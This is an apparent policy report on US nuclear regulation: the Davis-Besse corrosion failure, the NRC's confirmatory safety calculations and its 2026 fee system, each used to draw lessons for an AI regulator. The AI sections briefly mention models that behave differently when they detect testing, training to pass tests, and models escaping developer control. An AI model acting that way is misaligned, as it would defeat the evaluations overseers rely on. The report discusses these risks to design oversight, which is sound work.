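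The agency's risk estimate did not clearly support the decision either. NRC staff put the chance of a nozzle failure causing a loss of coolant at about 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such an accident would damage the core at about 1 in 370. Together, these gave an added risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year. The NRC would not generally approve a licence change that added more than 1 in 100,000. Its officials pointed out that the extension would last only seven weeks, but GAO found that the estimate for those weeks was still ten times what the guidance allowed for relaxing a plant's operating limits. GAO's consultants added that the calculation had left out corrosion of the head.

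The plant shut down in February as agreed. In early March, workers were withdrawing a repair machine from a cracked nozzle when the nozzle tipped sideways. Several inches of solid steel should have held it in place. Beside the nozzle, workers found a cavity with a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches, about the size of a pineapple. The cavity went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel and stopped at the stainless steel lining, which had a design thickness of three-sixteenths of an inch.

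The lining was not meant to hold the reactor's pressure, and it had bulged slightly and begun to crack. If it had given way and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. In 2004 the NRC preliminarily estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. The plant stayed closed until March 2004, and the shutdown and repairs cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

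### What the residents saw and passed on

An NRC task force investigated the agency's own part in the affair and concluded in its September 2002 report, *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, that the damage was preventable.

The resident inspectors had reported many of the signs. Five consecutive inspection reports in 1999 discussed the leakage or its effects. Their supervisor in the regional office recorded the symptoms in a logbook for about three years. He said he had normally raised such issues at the region's daily meeting, but most senior managers did not remember hearing about them. He also asked FirstEnergy about the leaks and received plausible explanations. Nobody in the regional office told the residents to investigate further.

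The residents did not pass on what they learned about the head itself. The senior resident knew about the boric acid on it in April 2000 but did not tell his supervisor or follow it up. He remembered white crystals and expected the company to deal with them, because he had reviewed its corrosion programme favourably the year before. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the residents photographs of rust-coloured deposits. That resident did not recall them but told GAO he would not have considered them significant at the time.

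The task force thought that by then the residents knew most or all of what they needed to work out that nozzles were leaking. The leak had persisted for years, rust was coming from an unknown source, and FirstEnergy had found deposits on the head at three successive refuellings.

People further from the plant were less likely to make the connection. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which began that same month, leakage below the legal limit counted as minor and was left out of inspection reports. In 2001 a team checking how FirstEnergy handled its problems saw a one-line summary of the company's record on the deposits, which didn't give their colour or quantity, and chose other items to examine. In 1999 NRC headquarters had closed its office for studying operating experience, which had about 33 staff. The agency also regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so managers spent less time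 discussing it.

### Why the NRC missed the corrosion

#### Too few inspectors

Davis-Besse was short of inspectors in 1999. It had only one resident inspector from November 1998 to October 1999, and he was also investigating a valve that boric acid had corroded. The plant received 1,422 hours of inspection in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 at the region's other single-reactor plants. The regional office's post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant during the 1998 and 2000 refuellings. Three other plants in the region were in long shutdowns and took up much of the office's attention.

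With more inspectors, the NRC might well have followed up the rust in 1999, but the shortage does not explain the missed opportunity in April 2000. In its inspection report for that April and May, the NRC (2000) listed a senior resident and a resident at Davis-Besse, along with help from a neighbouring plant. GAO doubted that inspectors would have pursued the signs even if the agency had filled every post.

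#### Inspectors who did not know what to look for

This explanation has the strongest evidence. All the inspectors the task force interviewed said they had received no training in boric acid corrosion or nozzle cracking. Two of the residents had arrived at Davis-Besse before qualifying as reactor inspectors. The NRC had a procedure for inspecting a plant's defences against boric acid, but it was optional and allowed only eight hours for the work. Inspectors used it at just 15 reactors in ten years. The agency cancelled it in September 2001, about six weeks after asking plants to look for cracked nozzles.

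The residents' ignorance was largely the agency's fault. Some people at the NRC knew of tests showing how fast wet boric acid could corrode steel, but most of the staff did not. Collins (2004) acknowledged an "institutional failure" in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* and listed new training and procedures. Hubert Bell, the agency's inspector general, argued in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (2004) that these measures dealt with boric acid but not with the poor communication between headquarters, the regions and inspectors. He had a point, since training on boric acid does little to prepare staff for the next unfamiliar problem.

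#### The company's schedule

FirstEnergy put production first. Besides cutting the cleaning short, it had for about a decade delayed a modification that would have made the reactor head easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. It had also reduced its engineering staff from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001.

It is harder to establish whether the NRC gave too much weight to the company's schedule. In December 2002 the inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the extension largely to spare FirstEnergy expense, and that it had in effect demanded "absolute proof" of danger before it would close a plant. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, rejected both findings on behalf of the commissioners. He wrote that safety came first and that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that the extension raised no significant safety concern. The task force, however, had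 found that a few staff members disagreed at the time. GAO could not determine the NRC's motive because the agency had kept so few records of its deliberations.

Both sides also claimed support from the cracks that FirstEnergy found after the shutdown. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, thought the cracks vindicated the staff who had wanted to close the plant. Meserve replied that they were no worse than the staff had predicted and posed no immediate danger. He was probably right about the cracks, but the staff had not predicted the corrosion beside them, which was much more dangerous.

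The hole had been growing for years, so the extension past 31 December does not explain why inspectors missed the corrosion. Closing the plant on that date would have revealed much the same cavity seven weeks earlier.

FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC. During the talks in autumn 2001, it showed the staff still images of clean nozzles but not the videos of the heavy deposits. In a 2006 agreement with the Justice Department, the company accepted responsibility for false statements to the NRC and paid $28 million. The NRC does have to rely heavily on what licensees tell it, as it complained to GAO, but checking what a company says is one of the main reasons to have inspectors on site.

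### The reforms and how well they lasted

The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. From February 2003 the NRC required more thorough examinations of reactor heads. It trained inspectors in boric acid corrosion, told resident inspectors to review trends at their plants twice a year, and required inspectors to examine three to six of each plant's problems in depth every year. GAO reported that the new inspection work would take at least 200 more hours per reactor each year. The NRC had difficulty finding staff for this work, and in May 2003 about 12 percent of sites still had only one resident inspector.

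GAO also recommended clear guidance on when to shut a plant down and a way to detect early signs that a company was neglecting safety. The NRC rejected both recommendations, saying that its existing guidance was sufficient and that looking for such signs would draw it into managing the plants. In 2006 it moved some way towards the second by adding safety culture (the priority a company gives to safety) to the Reactor Oversight Process.

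The rules on reactor heads have lasted best. The NRC made them permanent in 2008, and in 2010 FirstEnergy found cracked nozzles in Davis-Besse's replacement head before the cracks led to another cavity.

The broader reforms look less secure. In 2004, a team visited each plant every two years to inspect how it handled its problems. The 2026 cuts extend that interval to three years. With the higher threshold for findings, an unexplained leak that stays within the legal limit and leaves the equipment working could easily count as minor again.

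### What inspectors on site can and cannot do

Davis-Besse shows that inspectors can be on site and learn the right facts yet still not recognise the danger, so the number of inspectors at a plant is a poor measure of its safety. But visiting inspectors missed the corrosion too. In April 2000, a specialist came to watch tests on the head's weld in the same week that FirstEnergy filmed the deposits, and later remembered nothing unusual. Without resident inspectors, the NRC would have had the same blind spot and probably less information.

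Resident inspectors also helped the NRC after the accident by telling it, in February 2007, that FirstEnergy had commissioned a study for a dispute with its insurer. The study concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks, in which case inspectors would have had little chance of seeing it in 2000. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the rust in the filters from 1999, and the company had money at stake. Nuclear Engineering International reported that NRC investigators had found evidence of corrosion from 1998 or earlier.

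FirstEnergy eventually found the cavity because NRC headquarters had asked for nozzle inspections after the discovery at Oconee. The residents needed someone to compare plants in this way and tell them which small signs mattered. Examiners inside AI companies would need the same support, but those providing it would have far fewer past failures to learn from.

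## The research office that checks applicants' calculations

The NRC's Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, working with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, produced the estimate that the corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. Mostly, though, the office does the more routine work of helping the licensing staff decide whether to believe the calculations that companies submit. Sometimes it repeats a calculation with its own tools, which the NRC calls confirmatory analysis. Checking calculations would probably be the hardest of the NRC's functions for an AI regulator to copy.

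### Why Congress wanted a separate office

The regulators at the AEC, the NRC's predecessor, had no researchers of their own. The agency's safety research managers, 54 people in 1974, worked in the part of the agency that developed reactors, and they paid outside contractors to do the research, mostly in the AEC's own laboratories.

This arrangement came under attack in 1972 and 1973, when the AEC held long public hearings on emergency core cooling systems, which put water back into a reactor after a pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho, the emergency water had flowed out through the break without cooling the core. Some of the AEC's own laboratory scientists testified that they had less confidence in the computer models than the agency did.

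The Nixon administration's bill to split up the AEC would have left the new regulator to borrow researchers from the development agency or hire contractors. The Senate Committee on Government Operations argued in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) that this would leave the separation incomplete. It wanted the regulator to have its own research staff, with full access to the government's laboratories.

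House and Senate negotiators agreed but set limits. Their conference report describes the office's research as "confirmatory assessment" and opposes giving the NRC its own laboratories. The negotiators thought producing basic design data would create a conflict of interest, because the NRC would later have to defend the data. If an applicant's evidence was inadequate in some significant way, the NRC should refuse the licence rather than fill the gap itself. In return, the negotiators wanted the NRC to have all the data it needed to judge safety, and physical access to research, construction and operation.

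Under 42 USC 5845, the commissioners appoint the research director, who may report to them directly. The law's negotiators included this right so that the executive director could not keep bad news from the commissioners.

### Staff, money and the 2026 reorganisation

The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* divides research by what it supports:

| Research | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
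|---|---|---|
| Operating reactors | $42.6 million, 99 FTE | $36.0 million, 88 FTE |
| New reactors | $19.1 million, 57 FTE | $14.7 million, 46 FTE |
| Materials and waste, except fuel factories | $4.4 million, 7 FTE | $4.0 million, 7 FTE |
| Total | $66.1 million, 163 FTE | $54.7 million, 141 FTE |

These are budgets for research work, so they do not exactly match the office's headcount. In fiscal 2026 they came to about 7 percent of the NRC's money and 6 percent of its staff time.

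Part of the money goes to national laboratories, universities and other contractors. The NRC budgets an average of about $234,000 per FTE for supervisors and support staff. At that rate, the 163 research FTE would cost $38 million, leaving roughly $28 million, or two-fifths of the total, for outside work. National laboratories have traditionally received most of it. The NRC also had a separate university grant programme worth $12.4 million in 2026, but requested nothing for it in 2027.

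The request would cut research by 17 percent, about twice the cut for the agency as a whole. The NRC attributes the reduction for new reactors partly to the commissioners' decision to narrow the research and partly to a need to move resources from preparation to licensing. The projects that would lose funding include developing computer models and work on very small reactors. In the same year, the agency expects to review seven applications to build advanced reactors. Preparatory work should shrink once the tools are ready, but several of the new designs are not cooled by water, and the NRC has much less experience with them. If its models need more work, the staff will find out during the reviews.

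The research office remained separate in the 2026 reorganisation. According to Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization aims to speed up licensing* (2026), the NRC planned to combine licensing and inspection within each line of business, such as new reactors. The research office serves all of these lines and is now responsible for technical training, which might help specialists' knowledge reach inspectors. That knowledge had not reached them before Davis-Besse.

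### From a question to a calculation

Much of the office's work begins with a written request from a licensing office. The licensing staff might ask, for example, whether a new material for cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, would survive a particular accident. The two offices agree on the scope and a deadline. The research office then runs a computer model or arranges an experiment, usually at a laboratory, and sends a report or a new tool back to the licensing office, which makes the decision. The research office also starts some projects itself, to prepare for technologies that nobody has yet asked to license.

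The computer programs, which nuclear engineers call codes, each cover part of the problem:

| Code | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| SCALE | How neutrons behave in the fuel, how the fuel's composition changes, and how much heat and radiation it gives off |
| FAST | The temperature, internal pressure and deformation of a fuel rod as it ages and during a sudden change in power or cooling |
| TRACE | The flow of water and steam through the reactor, with pressures and temperatures, in normal running and in accidents |
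| MELCOR | What happens once the core overheats and melts, including how much radioactive material escapes |

Analysts often feed results from one code into another. SCALE can calculate how much heat the fuel still produces after shutdown, FAST can predict the condition of the rods when the accident starts, and TRACE can model the cooling they receive. Analysts need MELCOR only if that cooling fails.

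Two codes can agree because they contain the same mistake, so the NRC also compares its codes with experiments. The most ambitious was the Loss-of-Fluid Test in Idaho, which used a small working reactor in which researchers simulated a large break in the cooling system. In the first such test with nuclear heat, in December 1978, water cooled the fuel again within seconds, much sooner than the codes had predicted.

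### One accident, calculated twice

Suppose a company applies to run a new water-cooled reactor. Its accident analysis must include the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe. The water boils off or escapes in under a minute. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel until the emergency systems refill the vessel.

The cladding must not exceed 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit during this time. It normally runs at around 650. At high temperatures the zirconium in the cladding reacts with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat, and the reaction speeds up as the metal gets hotter. The reaction also makes the cladding brittle, so it may shatter when cold water reaches it. The AEC lowered the limit from an interim 2,300 degrees after the hearings of 1972 and 1973. A second limit allows no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness to oxidise.

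The company cannot know inputs such as the reactor's power, the size of the break and the rate of heat transfer exactly. One common method is to run the calculation 59 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their estimated ranges, and to report the highest temperature. Fifty-nine runs are enough because each has a 95 percent chance of landing below the temperature that only 5 percent of cases would exceed, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95 to the 59th power, or about 4.8 percent. The company can therefore be more than 95 percent confident that its highest result covers at least 95 percent of cases, provided the model and the input ranges are right.

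Say the highest result is 1,900 degrees. The NRC's analysts build their own model of the plant in TRACE from the company's drawings and data, and simulate the same break. Their peak is lower, at 1,850, but the cladding stays hot for a minute longer, which matters for the limit on oxidation. They ask the company to explain the difference. The company finds that it had assumed too much emergency water would reach the core. It corrects the error, and its calculated peak rises to 2,020.

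The figures are invented, but the procedure is realistic. The company still passes, with 180 degrees to spare instead of the 300 it had claimed. If the corrected figure had been 2,230, the company would have had to lower the reactor's power, improve the cooling or produce better evidence. Either way, the NRC's own result would not have become part of the licence, because the applicant has to make the case for safety.

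#### A real disagreement over fuel

Something similar happened with operating reactors. Uranium fuel conducts heat less well as it ages, so old fuel runs hotter inside and transfers more heat to the cladding when cooling is lost. Measurements at the Halden test reactor in Norway had shown this effect by the 1990s. The NRC included it in the code that preceded FAST, but a Westinghouse fuel code that many plants relied on did not account for it properly.

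In December 2011 the NRC warned plant owners that accident calculations based on the Westinghouse method could underestimate cladding temperatures. In early 2012 it formally required several owners to estimate the error. Some corrections exceeded 50 degrees, the point at which NRC rules treat a change as significant. Owners kept their results below 2,200 degrees partly by accepting tighter limits on how much power the hottest fuel rods could produce.

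In this case, an independent code changed how companies could run their reactors. But the NRC took more than ten years to act on an effect that its own code already included, and in the meantime it approved calculations that left the effect out. The agency did not consistently compare its code's results with the calculations it was approving.

### Is the second calculation worth it?

The NRC repeats only some of an applicant's calculations, though a company that has spent years on its safety analysis may see little point in paying for even that. The staff choose calculations where the design is new, the margin is small or the company's method is unfamiliar. For a routine change to a well-understood plant, they may simply read the analysis. A useful check can also cost much less than the original work, since the NRC's analysts do not have to design the reactor.

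Companies that already hold licences pay most of the cost, because the NRC generally recovers research spending through annual fees. Research on operating reactors costs about $450,000 a year for each of the 94 reactors. This is a small part of the cost of running a reactor, but the owner of a plant with no unusual problems might reasonably ask what it gets for the money.

Research has also saved the industry money. Until 1988, companies had to make pessimistic assumptions about a pipe break, including 20 percent more decay heat than the standard figure. Years of experiments, including the ones in Idaho, showed that these assumptions left more margin than necessary. The NRC then allowed realistic calculations if they accounted for uncertainty, and many plants used the extra margin to produce more power.

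The objection about contractors is harder to answer, because the national laboratories that work for the NRC also work for the Department of Energy, which promotes new reactors, and some work for reactor companies. Few other places have the necessary people and equipment. Federal law requires the NRC's contractors to disclose such conflicts, and the agency can refuse a contract or restrict what else the contractor does. The NRC's tools and an applicant's can also have common origins, a less obvious problem that disclosure does not address. TRACE combines older codes, including the Idaho laboratory's RELAP5. NuScale, the first company to win NRC approval for a small modular reactor, used its own version of RELAP5 for its accident analysis. An error in the original RELAP5 could survive in both, and probably only experiments would reveal it.

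The agency has good reason to keep expert staff even if contractors do much of the work, because somebody has to know which assumptions the two codes share. The NRC (1997) proposed a method for deciding how much expertise to keep. For each research area, the agency would identify the regulatory decisions that depended on the research, then the staff, contract money, skills and experimental facilities needed to support those decisions. An AI regulator could use the same method before asking for a budget.

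### What an AI regulator would need

#### The model itself

The NRC can build its own model of a reactor from drawings because the laws of heat and fluid flow are the same for everyone. An AI regulator could not reconstruct a frontier AI model from a description, so it would have to test the developer's actual model, perhaps on the developer's computers.

The access Congress's negotiators described in 1974 is a good starting point. For AI, it would include the version of the model the company intends to release, versions without the safeguards that block harmful requests, and records of how the company trained the model. Testing only the public version would show whether the safeguards stopped the testers, but not what the model could do if somebody got around them. The regulator would also need a way to confirm that the released model was the one it had tested.

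#### Computing power

An analyst can run TRACE on an ordinary server. Testing a frontier model requires the same kind of specialised chips that developers use to run it. Tests that involve long tasks and many attempts can be expensive, though testing still takes far less computing power than training. A regulator could probably afford to repeat a developer's tests, but it could not retrain the model to check whether a different training method would have been safer. It would also need computers that the developer could not monitor, or the developer would learn which questions the regulator was asking.

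#### Its own tests

The NRC publishes the methods used in its computer codes and much of the data behind them. This does no harm because publication doesn't change how a reactor behaves. But a developer that knows what is in an AI test can train a model to pass it, intentionally or not, and published questions tend to end up in training data. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. An AI regulator would therefore have to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly.

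The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and the British government's AI Security Institute already write such tests, although both are tiny compared with the NRC. They have a harder statistical problem than the reactor analyst with 59 runs. The analyst's method depends on drawing inputs from a known range, but people who want to misuse a model search for the one input that works. Even 59,000 failed attempts would therefore be fairly weak evidence about what a determined attacker will find.

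#### An agreed measure of risk

The NRC can compare very different problems by using a common measure, core damage frequency. This is the estimated chance, per year of operation, that a reactor's fuel will overheat and be seriously damaged. Analysts list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each happens. They multiply each frequency by the chance that the safety systems then fail, and add up the results. NRC staff did the same multiplication for the cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse. The NRC's general benchmark for a whole reactor is 1 in 10,000 a year.

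This measure was slow to gain acceptance. When the AEC's Reactor Safety Study published the first full estimates as a draft in August 1974, the regulatory staff who would soon form the NRC called it "a significant breakthrough", though they thought it overstated some accident probabilities and omitted others. An outside panel later concluded that the study had understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later restored interest in the method, because the study had identified small leaks and operator errors as important risks. The NRC did not adopt a general policy of using such estimates throughout its work until 1995.

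An agreed number also helps people hold the regulator to account. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) lists an investigation into an allegation that a change to a plant's operating limits departed from the core damage frequency goal. Nobody could make such a specific allegation against an AI regulator today. But the number is only as reliable as the list of accidents behind it, and the list for Davis-Besse left out corrosion.

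AI has no accepted equivalent. Developers publish scores on tests of hacking or biology, and several promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of capability, though companies set these levels differently. The scores and levels describe what a model can do, not the probability that anyone will be harmed. To estimate that probability, a regulator would also need to know how many people would try to misuse the model, how often safeguards fail and how well the intended victims are defended. There is even less data for estimating the risk from a model that might act against its users' wishes.

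More data may not be enough to fix this. Almost every reactor accident that could seriously harm the public involves damage to the core, so one measure covers most of the danger. An AI model could help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, or it could escape its developer's control, and these events have no common intermediate step that a regulator could count. A separate measure for each kind of harm seems more realistic than a single AI version of core damage frequency.

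A regulator could start work before it had even those. The AEC licensed reactors for more than a decade before anyone calculated a credible core damage frequency, and it relied on fixed limits like the one for cladding temperature. An AI regulator could set similar limits, for example by forbidding the release of any model that broke into a specified test network without help. The difficulty would be choosing the limit. Engineers could heat cladding in a laboratory and see when it became brittle, but no comparable experiment can show how capable a model has to be before it is too dangerous to release.

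## The 2026 fee schedule and who pays for the regulator

An applicant pays for the hours that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff spend checking its calculations. Companies that hold licences pay most of the agency's other costs through a yearly charge. The NRC set the current charges in *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), a final rule that appeared on 16 June and took effect on 17 August.

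Industry fees cover about five-sixths of the NRC's budget, but the agency is not financially independent because it cannot spend any of this money unless Congress lets it.

### From the budget to one reactor's bill

For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress gave the NRC an appropriation, or budget authority, of $971.5 million. The NRC then worked out what to charge:

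| Fiscal 2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Budget authority | 971.5 |
| Activities excluded from fees | 152.6 |
| To recover in fees, after a small billing adjustment | 818.8 |
| Part from service fees | 188.2 |
| Part from annual fees | 630.6 |

The NRC charges service fees by the hour for work done for one applicant or licensee, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant. Annual fees cover work that benefits a whole group of licensees, such as writing rules, and bring in more than three-quarters of its fee revenue.

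Taxpayers pay for the excluded activities. These include help for American companies that export nuclear technology ($20.6 million), preparing rules for advanced reactors ($19.2 million), general homeland security work ($14.4 million) and free licences for non-profit universities ($13.7 million). The law requires the NRC to recover approximately 100 percent of its budget after these exclusions, so fees cover 84 percent of the total budget.

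The agency divides its annual fees among classes of licensee. For power reactors, the calculation is:

| Power reactors, fiscal 2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| NRC budget for this class | 682.4 |
| Less expected service fees | −158.6 |
| Share of transport and waste work, with a billing adjustment | +3.8 |
| To recover in annual fees | 527.6 |
| Annual fee for each of 95 reactors | 5.554 |
| Fee for spent fuel storage and decommissioning | 0.325 |
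| Total annual bill for one reactor | 5.879 |

This class has 95 reactors, one more than the usual count of operating reactors, because Palisades in Michigan regained its operating status in 2025 after a long closure. The annual fee is the same for every reactor, whatever its size or safety record. The owner of a plant with two reactors therefore owes nearly $11.8 million a year, plus service fees for inspections. Reactor owners pay almost nine-tenths of all annual fees. About 2,200 users of radioactive materials pay another $47.3 million in total, and a typical medical licensee pays $23,300.

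Some of this money pays for things other than safety work. The NRC gives construction for an office relocation at its headquarters as one of the main reasons the reactor fee is higher in 2026.

### Where $337 an hour comes from

The NRC charges $337 for each hour of service. To get this figure, it adds up most of its costs and divides them by the hours that its direct staff, such as reviewers and inspectors, can spend on regulatory work:

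| Cost | $ million | $ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits of direct staff | 361.3 | 154 |
| Supervisors and other programme support | 115.3 | 49 |
| Corporate support and the Inspector General | 312.3 | 133 |
| Total | 788.9 | 337 |

The parts add up to a dollar less than the total because of rounding. The agency budgeted for 1,582 direct FTE and expected each to provide 1,481 hours, after subtracting leave, holidays, training and general administration. This comes to 2.34 million hours. The NRC generally bills separately for contractors who work on a particular case.

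Less than half of the hourly rate therefore pays for the person doing the work. Congress has tried to limit the overhead. Under the fee law, which FindLaw reproduces, corporate support should be no more than 28 percent of the NRC's budget request. For fiscal 2026 the NRC requested $309 million for corporate support, or about 32 percent. It could exceed the limit because the limit applies only "to the maximum extent practicable".

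The hourly rate rose 6 percent from $318 the year before. The costs used to calculate it fell 3 percent, but the number of available hours fell 9 percent, mostly because staff resigned. Had the hours stayed the same, the rate would have fallen to about $307. Spending on computer systems, rent and guards does not fall much when reviewers leave, so the hourly rate can rise as a regulator shrinks.

### How Congress came to charge for nearly everything

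Taxpayers paid for most of the NRC's work in its first decade. A 1952 law allowed federal agencies to charge identifiable recipients for services, but the NRC did not charge annual fees until fiscal 1987, twelve years after it opened. Congress decided in 1985 that the agency should recover a third of its budget from fees, and later raised the share to at least 45 percent for 1988 and 1989. The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 raised it to about 100 percent, less some excluded amounts.

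Near-full recovery raised a question of fairness because licensees were paying for international programmes and universities' free licences, which did not benefit them. From fiscal 2001 Congress reduced the share recovered by two percentage points a year until it reached 90 percent in 2005. Congress amended the 1990 provision seven times between 1992 and 2005, according to the legal history in GovInfo, the government's document service. It repealed the provision in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019.

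The 2019 law, whose fee provisions took effect in October 2020, replaced the flat 10 percent discount with a list of excluded activities. Under the law, reactor owners' annual fee should not exceed the 2015 fee adjusted for inflation. That ceiling is $6.537 million for 2026, nearly $1 million above the actual fee. The NRC may waive it for a year if it tells Congress in writing that the ceiling may compromise safety or security. The law also requires the agency to set schedules for its reviews, audit its invoices and give companies a fair way to dispute them.

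### Why the fees do not make the NRC independent

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets its money through the yearly spending bill for energy and water programmes (Congressional Research Service, 2025). For 2026, the NRC planned to recover $819.4 million in fees, but it still needed Congress's permission to spend the full $971.5 million it requested (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2025).

The NRC bases its fees on the budget Congress approves. Congress passed the 2026 budget in January, almost four months into the fiscal year. The NRC published its final fees in June and had until the end of September to collect them.

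Several companies asked the NRC to lower the 2026 fees by using money it had not committed in earlier years. The NRC replied that Congress would have to direct it to use the money and reduce the new budget accordingly. Congress had told it to use $12.4 million of leftover funds, but for a university programme.

The government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 reduced the work that the NRC could bill for, even though companies were willing to pay for reviews. The total the NRC had to recover stayed the same, so it made up for the lost service fees by charging reactor owners higher annual fees, although they had no role in the budget dispute that caused the shutdown.

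Congress lets some agencies spend the fees they collect without a yearly appropriation. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–74* (2026), which funds the NRC for 2026, lets the Fish and Wildlife Service spend its fees for approving non-toxic shotgun ammunition "without further appropriation". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, pays for nearly all its work with charges on the banks and needs no yearly appropriation. An AI regulator funded this way could stay open during a government shutdown, but Congress would have less control over it.

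Cutting the NRC's budget saves taxpayers little, because most of any saving goes to licensees in lower fees. This would largely be true of the cut the NRC has requested for fiscal 2027. Fee funding should in theory protect a regulator from cuts made only to save public money, but it has not protected the NRC from cuts made for other reasons.

### Objections to charging the industry

#### Fewer payers, higher bills

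When a licensee leaves, the others have to share the remaining costs. This happened to users of radioactive materials in 2026. Connecticut had become an Agreement State, taking over most regulation of these materials from the NRC, and the number of payers fell from about 2,300 to 2,200. The total the NRC had to recover from the group rose by only 1 percent, but the fee for a typical medical licensee rose by 8 percent.

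The effect on reactors has been smaller. If ten of the 95 closed and the budget stayed the same, the annual fee for each of the others would rise by about $650,000, or 12 percent. The fee would pass the legal ceiling only when about 80 reactors were left. But the number of reactors is now rising. The return of Palisades cut the annual fee for every other reactor by about $59,000, and two more closed plants may restart. The fee was $4.621 million in fiscal 2020, according to FindLaw, and has risen by 20 percent in six years, which is less than inflation. The objection is right about how the system works, but reactor owners have not yet suffered much from it.

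#### Paid by the hour

The NRC bills applicants by the hour but does not directly profit from slow reviews. Congress has already fixed the agency's spending, so an extra hour billed to an applicant only reduces what it needs to collect in annual fees.

Under the same rule, the NRC's total charges do not fall when it works faster. By 2026 it had greatly reduced the hours needed to renew a reactor licence and had finished a large review of a NuScale reactor design. Partly for these reasons, it expected $15.5 million less in service fees from the reactor class than the year before. That drop added about $163,000 to each reactor's annual fee. The owners as a group would save money only if Congress also reduced the budget. The system therefore gives the agency little financial reason to hurry, though these figures cannot show whether individual reviewers take longer than they should.

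#### The cost of applying

Applicants have to pay for a review before their reactor earns anything. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), an advocacy group for new reactors, argued that this held back innovation. It compared nuclear regulation to roads and bridges, which the public pays for, and asked the NRC to look for ways to defer fees for new applicants.

A full review can cost up to about $30 million at the normal rate, which is a small part of the price of a large nuclear plant but a lot for a start-up that has built nothing yet. It is hard to know how many companies this cost has deterred. The NRC does not expect the 2026 fee changes to affect which companies enter or leave the market, although it acknowledges that limits on fees might attract more applicants.

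#### Influence over the regulator

A reactor owner that dislikes an inspection report cannot withhold its fees. It can dispute an invoice, but the NRC sets charges by formula and does not lose its budget if one company pays late. In this respect, a compulsory fee is much safer than a voluntary contribution.

Fee payers have an interest in a smaller agency and can pursue it through Congress and comments on the fee rule. Of the ten submissions the NRC received on the 2026 rule, several criticised the size of its budget, and one questioned why overhead had barely fallen when so many staff had left. These are reasonable points, but nobody with a comparable financial interest was likely to ask whether the agency was spending enough.

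Under the staff's plan, the inspection cuts of March 2026 removed 773 hours of baseline inspection a year from a typical site, or about $260,000 in service fees at $337 an hour. Unless Congress also cuts the budget, the NRC will recover most of that money through annual fees. Plant owners therefore have a reason to ask for a smaller budget once the inspections are gone, which would make the inspections harder to restore.

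Fees are probably not the main source of industry influence. The inspector general thought the NRC had tried to spare FirstEnergy the expense of an early shutdown at Davis-Besse, and a shutdown costs a company much more than the NRC's fees. A regulator funded entirely by taxpayers would have faced the same pressure.

### A lower rate and capped fees

Congress responded to new applicants' complaints with the ADVANCE Act of 2024. Under the Act, companies seeking approval for advanced reactors have paid a reduced hourly rate for the main reviews since October 2025. The rate started at $148, and the 2026 fee rule raised it to $154. It covers the pay and benefits of direct staff in the reactor programme but no overhead. Taxpayers cover the missing overhead, which comes to $19.4 million in 2026, because the law adds it to the excluded activities. One commenter had worried that existing licensees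 would have to make up the difference. The lower rate for pre-application work expires in September 2030.

The NRC has also capped the total fee for many reviews. President Trump ordered fee caps and fixed deadlines for decisions in May 2025, and the caps took effect on 1 October 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Finalizes Fee Rule to Increase Cost Certainty* (2026) promises companies more certainty about what they will pay.

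The caps also reveal how much work the agency expects a review to take. It publishes one cap at each hourly rate and adds the cost of contractors to both. If the two caps assume the same work, the difference between them gives the number of hours:

| Review | Cap at $337 an hour, $ million | Cap at $154 an hour, $ million | Implied staff hours | Implied contracts, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
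| Standard design, nothing approved before | 32.7 | 16.6 | 88,000 | 3.0 |
| Combined licence to build and run a reactor, nothing approved before | 30.1 | 14.6 | 85,000 | 1.5 |
| Combined licence, with site and design already approved | 15.0 | 7.7 | 40,000 | 1.5 |
| Construction permit | 18.3 | 10.0 | 45,500 | 3.0 |
| Operating licence | 21.7 | 10.7 | 60,000 | 1.5 |

At 1,481 hours per person a year, 85,000 hours is about 57 years of work for one person. The NRC's review-hour figures are upper limits, and it expects many reviews to take less time, but they are a useful guide for anyone who wants an AI agency to license models as the NRC licenses reactors. An agency with 100 reviewers could complete fewer than two reviews of that size a year. Using an approved site and design halves the work of reviewing a reactor. An AI regulator could reduce its work in the same way only if developers reused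 parts that it had already examined.

Once the NRC accepts a complete application, it must set a lower cap if the case looks too simple to warrant the maximum for its category. It can raise the cap later only for "applicant failure", meaning an act or omission by the applicant that a diligent company could reasonably have controlled. The NRC must not have caused the problem, and the problem must lead to a substantial delay or a significant increase in work.

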